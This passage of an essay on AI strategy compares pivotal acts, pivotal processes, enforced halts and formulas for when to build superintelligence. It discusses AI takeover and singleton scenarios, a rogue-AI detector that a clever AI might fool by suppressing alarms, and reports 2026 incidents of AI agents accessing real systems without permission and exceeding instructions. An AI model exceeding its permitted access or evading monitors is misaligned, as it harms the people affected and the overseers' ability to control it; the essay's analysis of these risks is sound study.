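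In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks how capable a singleton would have to be to reach a great future. He calls a singleton wise if it is patient and understands existential risks. A wise singleton passes the wise-singleton sustainability threshold if it could eventually settle and rebuild a large part of the accessible universe, provided it faced no intelligent opposition. It doesn't need spacecraft at the start, only enough capability to survive while it acquires what it lacks.

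Bostrom thinks this threshold is low enough that a limited superintelligence would pass it even if it could only instruct a human helper through a screen. He thinks a singleton with no more technology or intelligence than people have now would pass it too. It could first improve education and collective decision-making, and put off synthetic biology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence until it had thoroughly reviewed its options.

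Such a singleton could wait without adding much risk, because natural risks are small. At Ord's figure of about 1 in 10,000 per century, a delay of a thousand years adds about 0.1% in existential risk. If the delay cut the risk of building superintelligence from 10% to 1%, it would remove ninety times as much risk as it added.

Bostrom suggests that humans may have passed the threshold 20,000 years ago, with stone axes and fire, though he admits that no singleton could have formed then. One reader objects, in the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, that people without writing or accumulated knowledge were closer in capability to chimpanzees than to modern humans. Another replies that these people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did.

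The claim about present technology has better support. *Can catch up growth take us to stars* (2012) describes a world where technology stops at roughly its current level but people use it everywhere and to its limits. If the whole world had Sweden's income per head and spent as large a share of it on research as Sweden does, research spending would rise almost eightfold. Better farming and a mostly vegetarian diet could support perhaps eight times as many people. Better upbringing and genetic selection might double average income. Together these changes would multiply research more than a hundredfold, and that research could continue for the roughly one billion years the Earth has left.

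This suggests that humanity's current methods could take it very far, but it doesn't show that humanity would survive long enough to get there. The essay assumes that population keeps growing until food becomes scarce, and that successful institutions spread partly by conquest. A patient singleton probably wouldn't behave this way. Doing a hundred times as much research would also mean drawing inventions from Bostrom's urn much faster, including any dangerous ones.

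Bostrom's argument therefore depends mostly on the absence of rivals. Suppose a safe future requires a thousand years of restraint with some technology, and each independent government has a 1% chance per century of abandoning that restraint. One world government would have a 90% chance of maintaining it for the whole period. Ten governments would have a 37% chance of all maintaining it, and two hundred would have about a 1 in 500 million chance.

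Bostrom's low threshold applies to a singleton that already exists. An AI might need to be more capable to create one, because it would have to beat any powers that resisted. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help, including hacking, strategy and technology research. An agent has one only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of the world combined. He thinks a superintelligence far enough ahead of its rivals could form a stable singleton. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence has to bring a similar gain in power. Brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Davis suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, an AI would find it harder to overcome opposition, but Bostrom's threshold would not change because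 it assumes there is no opposition.

### Pivotal acts and the acute risk period

Yudkowsky assumes a world with many rivals. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which developed the idea of a pivotal act. Arbital, a website that explains many of his ideas, defines the term in *Pivotal act* as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later".

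The word "pivotal" originally covered any event with such a large effect, including an AI destroying humanity. This made it hard to ask what the easiest pivotal act was, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In late 2021, MIRI researchers narrowed the term to events that secure a good future or make one much more likely, and used "existential catastrophe" for the bad events.

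Arbital tries to stop people from stretching the term "pivotal act" to cover any useful work. Curing cancer doesn't count, because the danger from AI would remain. Enhancing human intelligence well beyond its present limits might count. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is only a borderline case. Bostrom expects more from a wise singleton, but his singleton is wise by definition, and a world government with good monitoring might not be.

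MIRI uses the term "acute risk period" for the time when a pivotal act would be needed. During this period, somebody could destroy the world soon after learning how to build AGI. In Yudkowsky's best case, only a few organisations have AGI for the first three months to two years. In that time, one or more of them must use it to stop anybody from building an AI that kills everyone. A stable period would follow, in which people could study AI, improve their judgement and decide what they want from the long-term future.

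The advice is therefore to choose, from the acts that would end the acute risk period, the one for which an AI would be easiest to align. An AI built for one limited task needs fewer abilities than one that runs the future on humanity's behalf. According to Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the limited AI could also ask its users to clarify ambiguous instructions, and its developers wouldn't have to specify everything people value.

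MIRI called the least capable AI that would suffice a "minimal aligned AGI". *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that "minimal" describes the AI's capability, not the amount of safety work, which some readers had misunderstood. Developers should put as much effort as they can into alignment and give the AI no more capability than it needs, since every extra ability is another thing to align. They also shouldn't count on its weakness to keep them safe, because a good design should fail safely even if the AI turns out much smarter than they intended.

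### How capable is enough?

Yudkowsky's benchmark is a task in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Copying the cells takes great capability. Making strawberries rather than something else shows that people can direct the AI, and stopping afterwards shows that it has no further plans of its own. Some researchers who share his view think the most promising pivotal acts are about as difficult as this task.

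One critic proposed a more ordinary test, having a robot make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. A defender of the strawberry task replied that coffee is far too easy, because a person could steer the robot by remote control. Another critic thought that copying a strawberry would mostly require solving a very large number of moderately hard problems, many of them specific to strawberries. If so, a large group of automated researchers might manage it with enough time, without a superintelligence.

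But there may not be enough time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of research in a decade. At that pace, two years would yield about twenty years of progress, and three months about two and a half years. Either seems too little to get from today's biology to copying a strawberry cell by cell. An AI that had to do this within Yudkowsky's window would probably need to be superintelligent, at least in science and engineering.

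Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is even harder. An AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most AI runs on. He says he wouldn't do this, because it would need far too much alignment work. He uses it to convey how much power a pivotal act requires and how politically unacceptable it would be. He has another act in mind that he thinks is easier to align, but he doesn't say what it is, so nobody else can check how capable an AI it would need, which is a serious gap in an argument about minimum capability.

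Arbital also gives a less forceful example. An AI with advanced nanotechnology scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software (whole-brain emulation) at 10,000 times normal speed. Each researcher would have 27 years to work on alignment in one day, and 2,500 years in three months. They might still fail, but they would have a much better chance than researchers racing against the rest of the world at normal speed.

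Whole brain emulation wouldn't destroy anyone's property, and the AI wouldn't need to understand human minds in detail. But it would still have to invent a way to scan a brain and run it accurately, so it isn't clear that a weaker AI could do it. A reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update objected that emulation is decades away, while dangerous AI may be only a few years away. This is a good objection to waiting for people to invent emulation, but it has less force if an AI invents it. In that case, though, somebody must already have built a very powerful AI safely.

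### Why Yudkowsky thinks weaker systems would fail

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which Critch quotes, Yudkowsky argues that there are no weak pivotal acts, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to prevent everyone else from building AGI. He adds that if a weak act were enough, people could probably do it themselves. His example is an AI that improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. This might be pleasant, but it wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so a year later.

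This argument is convincing about a single project trying to stop unwilling rivals. Such a project can't rely on persuasion, so it needs either force or a discovery that makes the rivals irrelevant. The argument is much less convincing about AI that helps people agree. Governments haven't yet agreed to restrict AI, but that doesn't show that no tool could help them. A trustworthy inspection system, for example, might make an agreement possible without force.

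Yudkowsky could reply that agreements are unlikely within two years, and he may be right. But that claim rests on politics and timing rather than on the nature of AI, and it would be weaker if governments started negotiating several years before anyone had AGI.

### Would a pivotal act buy enough time?

Destroying every rival's chips might gain less time than it seems to, because people could build new chips or find other ways to compute. Even with no competitors left, the group that destroyed the chips might fear a coup or lose confidence that it could control its AI for much longer. It could then feel forced to launch a permanent, autonomous AI before working out what that AI should aim for.

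Arbital defines a pivotal act by its effect on the distant future and doesn't mention a minimum delay. Some defenders of the concept misread this definition when they reply that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal. The fifty emulated researchers count as pivotal because they would greatly improve the odds, though they might run out of time or fail to solve the problem. Adding ample time to the definition would only change the question from whether a pivotal act would buy enough time to whether melting the chips was a pivotal act, which the people planning it couldn't know in advance.

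*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* criticizes the opposite error, using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A reply under the post better explains when delay is enough. If a second plan would secure a good future as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI, then an act that gives humanity those six years is pivotal, but without such a plan the act only postpones the danger.

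Suppose researchers have a 10% chance per year of solving whatever problem remains. Two years of safety would give them a 19% chance of success, and twenty years would give them 88%. They would need 66 years for 99.9%. An act that provided twenty years of safety would be very valuable, but it would still leave a 12% chance that the danger returns with the problem unsolved.

A pivotal act may still leave substantial existential risk. Arbital compares AI development to dealing cards until a red or a black ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a disastrous one. Raising the share of red aces from 50% to 51% wouldn't be pivotal, but raising it from 10% to 90% would, even though a one in ten chance of catastrophe would remain. So showing that an AI could carry out a pivotal act doesn't show that it would bring existential risk close to zero.

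### MIRI's turn towards a halt

MIRI no longer expects anyone to build an AI that could safely carry out a pivotal act in time. In 2017, when its strategy centred on a minimal aligned AGI, it started a new research programme. According to its 2024 strategy update, it later lost too much hope in the programme to keep it as its main effort. It spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans and explaining its views, and has since turned to policy and public communication.

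MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls on governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It says the field is nowhere near being able to give such an AI the right goals. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive near-term policy response.

The institute has therefore stopped looking for the least capable AI that would save the world and now asks that no such AI be built. This is closer to Bostrom's view than it may appear. If humanity already has the capabilities of a successful wise singleton and lacks only unity and wisdom, governments should work on those two before building anything more powerful. A halt to building such AI would supply a little of that unity, though only for one technology.

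*MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, by an outside commentator, describes the halt as a plan that MIRI expects to fail but considers the least hopeless available. The commentator adds that nearly everyone else who has thought seriously about the danger estimates it to be lower, including experienced researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano. That disagreement matters a great deal for whether a halt is worth its downsides, but less for whether it would work, which depends on whether and for how long governments could enforce it.

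### Pivotal processes

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak and safe AI could end the danger by itself. Unlike Yudkowsky, he concludes that if one organisation can bring about the whole change only with a dangerously powerful AI, many organisations should each bring about part of it. He calls the result a pivotal outcome, and the combined work of many institutions a pivotal process.

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". People would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, far more secure, and install emitters that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable computers that appear to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them and each government installed them on its own territory. Critch admits that the example would need many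 more details and improvements to make the world safe.

He has two main objections to planning a unilateral act. First, a laboratory that intends to destroy everyone else's GPUs will frighten its rivals, who may rush to build a powerful AI first and carry out their own act. The intention alone can therefore increase the danger. Second, the laboratory would have to recruit people willing to violate property rights and national borders for what they see as the greater good. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company.

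A process that many institutions carry out can go one step at a time, and people can correct mistakes before the whole world has changed. Critch claims that this is safer and more practical than relying on one institution, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounds less frightening than melting GPUs only because the description is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and he asked what violence they would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether the promised security meant that superhuman AI had rewritten all software to resist even hardware attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program changes data in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells.

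A reader with knowledge of hardware replied that Rowhammer requires detailed knowledge of the target, a way to run code on it and plenty of uninterrupted time. Engineers can defeat it without superhuman AI, for instance by having three separate computers vote on every result. Simple systems that never run outside code can be very secure. But another reader pointed out that a detector of rogue AI couldn't be simple. It would have to process information from many other computers and receive regular updates, and a clever AI might exploit either. The AI could also suppress the alarm, or send a false signal that the emitters had fired.

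False alarms from the emitters would cause trouble even without an attack. Suppose the system checks 10,000 data centres once a day and wrongly detects a rogue AI in one check out of ten million. It would fire at an innocent data centre about once every three years. If the emitters work by setting off explosives, as one reader suspected, and the data centre is in a hostile country, a false alarm might start a war.

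Yudkowsky's reply is a strong objection to the immune system but a weaker one to the idea of a pivotal process. Governments that each inspect their own data centres under a treaty needn't form a world dictatorship. Their chance of success depends on how many of them have to take part. Suppose twenty governments each independently have a 95% chance of doing what they promised. If all twenty must do so, the plan has a 36% chance of success. If any fifteen are enough, the chance is over 99.9%. Dividing the work therefore makes a plan more reliable when others can make up for a failure, but less reliable when a single failure is fatal. Clean air is mostly the first kind of plan, since an epidemic can die out even if some countries do badly, while stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI is closer to the second.

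A critic of pivotal acts makes a more general case for gradual change in the comments on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. The critic argues that a nuclear power station is safe because engineers add protection at many points and prevent failures from spreading, not because of one heroic intervention. The critic also expects developers to have growing commercial reasons to align their AI, though not strong enough to guarantee safety. A defender of pivotal acts replies that AGI is a new kind of event, so general lessons about complex systems may not apply, and that humanity will need some new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

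The comparison with a power station is helpful but incomplete, because an AI, unlike a reactor, might look for ways around its safety systems. The defender is also right that helpful measures may never end the acute risk period, even together. Even the critic agreed that the question of what the safe end of a plan would look like is worth asking.

### Comparing the proposals

Four tests bring out the differences between these proposals. The capability levels are partly inferences, since only Bostrom states his clearly.

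| Proposal | AI capability required | Effect on risk over time | Assumption about rivals | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise singleton | None beyond today's, once the singleton exists | Keeps risk low while it stays united and wise | It has none | Depends on how it came to power and whether people can correct it |
| Melting all GPUs | Superintelligence, at least in engineering | Buys time, unless a lasting solution follows | They are months behind and can't resist | Very low, since one group imposes its plan on everyone |
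| Emulating researchers | Probably about the same | Buys research time, but leaves rivals free to continue | They won't cause a catastrophe before the researchers finish | Better, although the fifty researchers gain great power |
| Halt by governments | None, though tools could help inspectors | Buys time for as long as it holds | Every country able to build superintelligence complies | High under a fair treaty, lower if a few states enforce it on the rest |
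| Pivotal process | Possibly tools and automated researchers, but unclear | Could keep risk low if institutions maintain it | Enough of them cooperate | Potentially the highest, since many institutions consent |

The more opposition an AI must overcome, the more capable it has to be. If everyone agrees, AI may not be needed at all. If one project has to defeat all the others within months, it probably needs superintelligence. Anyone who claims that only superintelligence could end the danger is therefore also claiming that the necessary political agreement won't come in time.

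Most of these proposals also deal mainly with AI. Even if one of them removed the risk from unaligned AI, 8.7% would remain over a century on Ord's figures, so people would have to use the time they gained to deal with engineered pandemics and whatever else emerged. Only Bostrom's singleton covers all the dangers, and it does so by assuming the political unity that the other proposals try to do without or build step by step.

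A pivotal process looks like the best of these to try first, because its early steps, such as better computer security and agreed inspections, are useful even if the later ones fail. But nobody has described a complete process that would work. A forceful pivotal act has a clearer end point, but a project that attempts one must first build the kind of AI it is meant to guard against, while staying ahead of rivals who may be hurrying because they have heard about the plan.

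## Weighing the risk of building such an AI against the risk of waiting

An AI capable of removing most other existential risks may itself be the largest one. Ord estimates that unaligned AI accounts for more than half of the total existential risk this century. Waiting gives researchers time to make such an AI safer, but the pandemics and wars it was supposed to prevent can happen in the meantime.

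### A formula for building or waiting

Suppose the other dangers carry a hazard rate of b per year. Building the AI now carries a risk of p0, and building it after T years of safety research carries a smaller risk of p1. Suppose also that an AI that turns out well ends all the other dangers. If people build now, the total existential risk is p0. If they wait, humanity has to survive T years and then the transition, so the total is

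1 − (1 − b)^T × (1 − p1).

Waiting is safer whenever this comes to less than p0.

The figures in the table are only illustrative. T is 20 years, and the risk from AI falls from 10% to 5% in that time.

| Hazard rate from other dangers (b) | Risk during the wait | Total if people wait | Total if they build now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 2.0% | 6.9% | 10% |
| 0.27% a year | 5.3% | 10% | 10% |
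| 0.5% a year | 9.5% | 14.1% | 10% |

Waiting is safer if b, the yearly existential risk from everything except unaligned AI, is 0.1%, but building now is safer if b is 0.5%. Ord's estimates for these other dangers come to 8.7% over a century, or about 0.09% a year, so with his figure for b and these figures for AI, people should wait. Building now would be safer only if the other dangers were more than three times as great as he thinks.

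The formula is biased toward building early because it assumes that a good AI removes all other risk. If the AI removed only half of it, waiting would be slightly safer at b = 0.5%, with a total risk over the next 20 years of 14.1%, compared with 14.4% for building now.

None of these totals is near zero. Even if the other dangers vanished during the wait, the transition would still carry its 5% risk, so the total can never be lower than that. The AI might afterwards reduce the hazard rate to 1 in a million per century, but humanity would have at most a 95% chance of reaching that period. Superintelligence could therefore bring existential risk close to zero in later centuries without bringing the total risk over the whole future close to zero.

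### When to stop waiting

Twenty years was an arbitrary choice. If the risk from AI falls steadily, at a continuous rate r per year, there is a best time to build. Another short delay is worthwhile as long as it removes more AI risk than it adds background risk. The two balance when the risk from AI, p, has fallen to

p = b / (b + r).

This agrees with an earlier model by Binder, which Bostrom summarises in a footnote to his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. The next table starts from an AI risk of 10% and gives the best length of wait and the lowest total risk that people could achieve.

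| Hazard rate from other dangers | Time for AI risk to halve | Best wait | Lowest total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 20 years | 37 years | 6.3% |
| 0.1% a year | 5 years | 19 years | 2.6% |
| 0.1% a year | 1 year | 6 years | 0.75% |
| 0.5% a year | 20 years | None | 10% |
| 0.5% a year | 5 years | 8 years | 7.1% |
| 0.5% a year | 1 year | 4 years | 2.6% |

Fast safety research helps a lot because it lowers the risk from AI and shortens the wait. But the total risk falls slowly as research speeds up. If other dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, getting the total down to 1 in 10,000 would require the risk from AI to halve about every two and a half days. Reducing the other dangers by ordinary means would also help, because waiting would then add less risk.

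McAleese's 2022 essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches a similar conclusion without the formula. Delay gives people more time to work on alignment, but it also exposes them for longer to synthetic biology, molecular nanotechnology and other new technologies that a superintelligence might have made safe. According to the essay, delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise.

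The rule is a good first guess, but it leaves out how fast safety research lowers the risk from AI. If the research made no progress at all, waiting would only add background risk, even if the risk from AI were 50% and the background risk were 1%. If progress were very fast, a short wait could reduce the total risk even if the risk from AI were smaller than the background risk.

The essay also mentions war and a hardware overhang as complications. An overhang would build up if chips kept improving while AI development was paused, and AI would then advance in one large jump when work resumed. If that jump made the later AI more dangerous, raising p1 from 5% to 9% in the 20-year example, the total risk from waiting would be 10.8% even at b = 0.1%, and building now would be slightly safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth doesn't settle whether to build now or wait, since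 they assume that every technology that affects risk speeds up together.

### Bostrom's case for building fairly soon

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks for the launch date that would give people alive today the longest or best lives. He considers only their interests, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting perspective. About 170,000 people die every day, and if a superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each day's delay would mean many deaths that it could have prevented. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

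He assumes that an average person has 40 years left to live. With an aligned superintelligence, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

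That calculation allows only for launching now or never. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for safety research, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)],

where m0 is the present death rate (1 in 40 a year), m1 is the death rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r is again the rate at which the risk from AI falls. If the logarithm is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

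According to the table of results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people should launch immediately even at a 95% risk of extinction if safety research makes no progress. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch immediately at an initial risk of 5%, wait about eight months at 20%, and wait 9.4 years at 50%. The longest waits occur when the risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible. The table's entry of 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year is wrong. A reader who recalculated it got about 31.4 years, and the formula confirms this.

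The formula is the same as the one for minimising existential risk, except that m0, the rate at which individuals die, replaces b, the rate at which humanity might be destroyed. At 2.5% a year, m0 is 25 times larger than a b of 0.1%, so waiting looks far more harmful. Suppose the AI starts with a 20% chance of causing extinction, and research lowers this by 10% a year.

| | Longest lives for people alive today | Lowest existential risk, with b = 0.1% |
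|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of waiting | 2.5% chance that a given person dies | 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe |
| AI risk at which to launch | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Best wait | 8 months | 29 years |
| Total existential risk | About 19% | 3.8% |

Both columns describe the same AI and the same research. Nearly the whole disagreement between them comes from whether future generations count.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic, and the best wait in this example changes but stays short. If people value future years less, at a discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait rises to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, they should launch immediately. If each extra year of life matters somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years.

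### Moving quickly, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will apply to it. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress just after AGI becomes possible, followed by diminishing returns.

In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. Five more years, with the risk falling 5% a year, would lower it only to about 8%. If AGI would by default arrive in five years with a 20% risk, but people could choose their speed, the best plan in the model is to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

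Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly towards AGI but be prepared to slow down before deploying it widely. This depends on a burst of safety progress once researchers can study the finished system, and nobody has measured how large that burst would be. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system than from its predecessors, there would be much less reason to rush towards it. The advice also depends on somebody being able to stop at that point, when the rewards for continuing would be greatest.

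People can use tests to decide when to end the pause. In Bostrom's version of this idea, an AI with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so tests can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is then better than a fixed pause, though it doesn't always make the launch safer. Testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% in one scenario, but raises it from 15.4% to 16.9% in another, because good results let people launch about two years sooner. These results assume that decision-makers act on bad results and that developers interpret the tests correctly.

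The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill may not survive even a short delay, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait. People with miserable lives have less to lose if the launch goes badly. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour an earlier launch.

He writes that his analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy, and he leaves existential risk to later work, which he admits might never get done. In a footnote, he cites his 2003 result that even very long delays can be best for humanity's future if they lower existential risk.

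### Objections and replies

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who considers Bostrom one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, calls Bostrom's argument reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if only the wellbeing of people alive today mattered. Häggström thinks policymakers will remember the bold claim, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to study now and what to postpone.

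Several readers make the same complaint in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a sensible mixture of views, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments act more like people who care about present citizens than like people who care equally about everyone who might ever live. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that hardly any politician would be indifferent. The critic seems right, since governments' low spending on the distant future doesn't show that voters would accept a one in five chance of extinction.

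Another reader calculated how much it would matter if people cared a little about future generations. In the 20% example, people who launch after eight months can expect 1,120 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% by the formula, compared with 18.6% after eight months. If they gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table. This is the most damaging criticism, because the reader accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about AI and medicine and still gets a very different answer.

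Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. The formulas can't resolve this objection, because they only help calculate which choice gives the best odds and don't settle who may make it. But a permanent halt would also decide the matter for everybody, including old people who might prefer to take the risk.

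Bostrom conceded more in his replies to other objections. One reader pointed out that in the simplest model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which most people would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that this model only shows when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it leaves out how fairly the gains and losses are spread. Others complained that he never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He agreed that such progress would be a good reason to wait longer. In one of his scenarios with a 50% initial risk, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates have already fallen to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve.

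People who follow the model would eventually launch even if they recalculated every year, because the risk from AI would be lower each time and the remaining wait would shrink as planned. One reader had worried that they would never launch, since each year they would again find that they should wait three more.

A more serious gap is the possibility that an AI could produce something worse than death. Several readers feared that a few people with an obedient superintelligence might rule everyone else forever. Such a dystopia belongs in p0 and p1 in the formula for existential risk, but in Bostrom's model it would count as a successful launch as long as people lived long and fairly pleasant lives.

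### An enforced halt

MIRI's governance researchers want governments to build the means of stopping AI before they have agreed to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls this an Off Switch, meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to monitor dangerous AI work everywhere and shut it down. The next step would be a Halt, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until researchers had good reason to be confident that work could safely resume, which might take decades.

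Barnett and Scher, who wrote the paper, compare the Halt with three alternatives. In a US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and uses it to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch is roughly the world of 2025, where private companies develop AI with little regulation. In Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements.

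| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The argument for an Off Switch is stronger than the argument for using it immediately. Someone who thinks p0 is 1% could still want governments to be able to stop if that estimate turned out to be wrong. That ability would also help against terrorists and in international crises.

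Enforcement would start with computing power, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Governments would have to know where the chips are and check how their owners use them. They would also have to keep thieves from copying existing models, protect the research secrets that make training cheaper, and plan for emergencies in which somebody has already broken the rules. Even then, countries outside the agreement could carry on developing advanced models.

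Better algorithms would make a halt harder to enforce every year. Suppose a dangerous AI takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse report. After five years it would take about 400 chips, and after ten years, about two. Research would probably slow greatly during a halt, since nobody could test new methods at full scale. But a halt meant to last decades would still have to restrict some research as well as hardware.

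Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries, or into secret military programmes if the rules exempt national security. Enforcement might make the world more totalitarian. A ban might also become permanent by default. He is least worried about a leading developer using up its own lead on extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, though this also means it would be short. He considers an international ban less likely than a national one to drive work into military programmes, but more likely to last forever.

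The formula can also include the risk that a halt breaks down, which a single careless project would be enough to cause. Suppose a 20-year halt lowers the risk from AI from 10% to 5% if it holds, but a secret project builds the AI and the risk rises to 30% if the halt breaks down. With b at 0.1%, the halt is safer than building immediately only if its chance of breaking down is below about 13%.

People who think p0 is very high will find the same halt much easier to justify. If p0 is over 90%, as MIRI estimates, a failed halt can't make matters much worse. Disagreement about a halt therefore seems to come mostly from different estimates of p0, and only partly from different views of politics.

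A halt by itself also wouldn't bring existential risk close to zero, because the other dangers would continue. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that a halt isn't a complete strategy.

### What the events of 2026 add

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic accessed real computer systems without permission, in some cases while the companies were testing the agents. Both companies paused some of their training. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Earlier in the year, Häggström had criticised him for insisting that pushing ahead was the only option.

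The incidents show that capable agents sometimes exceed their instructions and that developers can't always contain them. This is direct evidence against any estimate of p0 that assumes current containment always works. But nobody can calculate p0 from the incidents, because the agents didn't try to take over the world, and people discovered what they had done and responded. A future AI might be better aligned, or better at avoiding detection.

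The more surprising such incidents would be if AI were safe, the more they should raise an estimate of the risk. Suppose somebody thinks AI is either hard to align, with a 50% risk of catastrophe, or fairly easy, with a 2% risk, and gives the hard case a one in six chance, which makes their p0 10%. If incidents like these are twice as likely in the hard case, p0 should rise to about 16%. If their probability is 90% in the hard case and 80% in the easy one, it should rise only to about 11%. Careless engineering could produce many of these incidents in both cases, so the smaller increase may be closer to the truth.

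The pauses show that leading companies will sometimes stop profitable work when they see a specific danger. This makes Bostrom's plan of pausing late somewhat more plausible, but the pauses were voluntary and covered only part of the companies' work. A pause that OpenAI announced in August lasted two weeks. Even at the fastest rate of safety progress in Bostrom's main scenarios, two weeks would only lower a 10% risk to about 9.5%. Halving the risk would require every developer close to the frontier to hold back for more than a year.

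## Checking whether the risk would stay low

Suppose humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI, and the AI reduces existential risk to 1 in a million per century. For humanity to have a long future, the risk would have to stay low for much longer than any government has ever lasted.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the strongest technical case that an institution could last far longer. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It says little about how likely anyone is to build one.

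Finnveden and colleagues use "AGI" to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They don't assume superintelligence, but they do assume that people can learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, which might take further work after AGI arrives. An institution that already dominated the world would face an easier version of this problem than today's companies, because it could ban rival systems and then use AI that was slow, expensive and thoroughly inspected. If nobody solves even the easier version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world.

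The institution would also need to start out strong. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to set it up and let it defend itself, which would make it a singleton or something close to one.

### Why earlier institutions fell

No state has lasted even 10,000 years, which seems to be evidence against the idea. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AGI could remove most of the usual causes of collapse.

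| Cause of collapse or change | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign enemies | The Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese communism changed when new leaders took over | AI systems don't age, and backups can replace any that are lost |
| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | An institution that already dominates can survive changes that favour its opponents |
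| Disloyal supporters | Armies carry out coups, or stand aside during them | Loyal AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials |

It's unclear how much each cause matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

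### Storing a goal for a billion years

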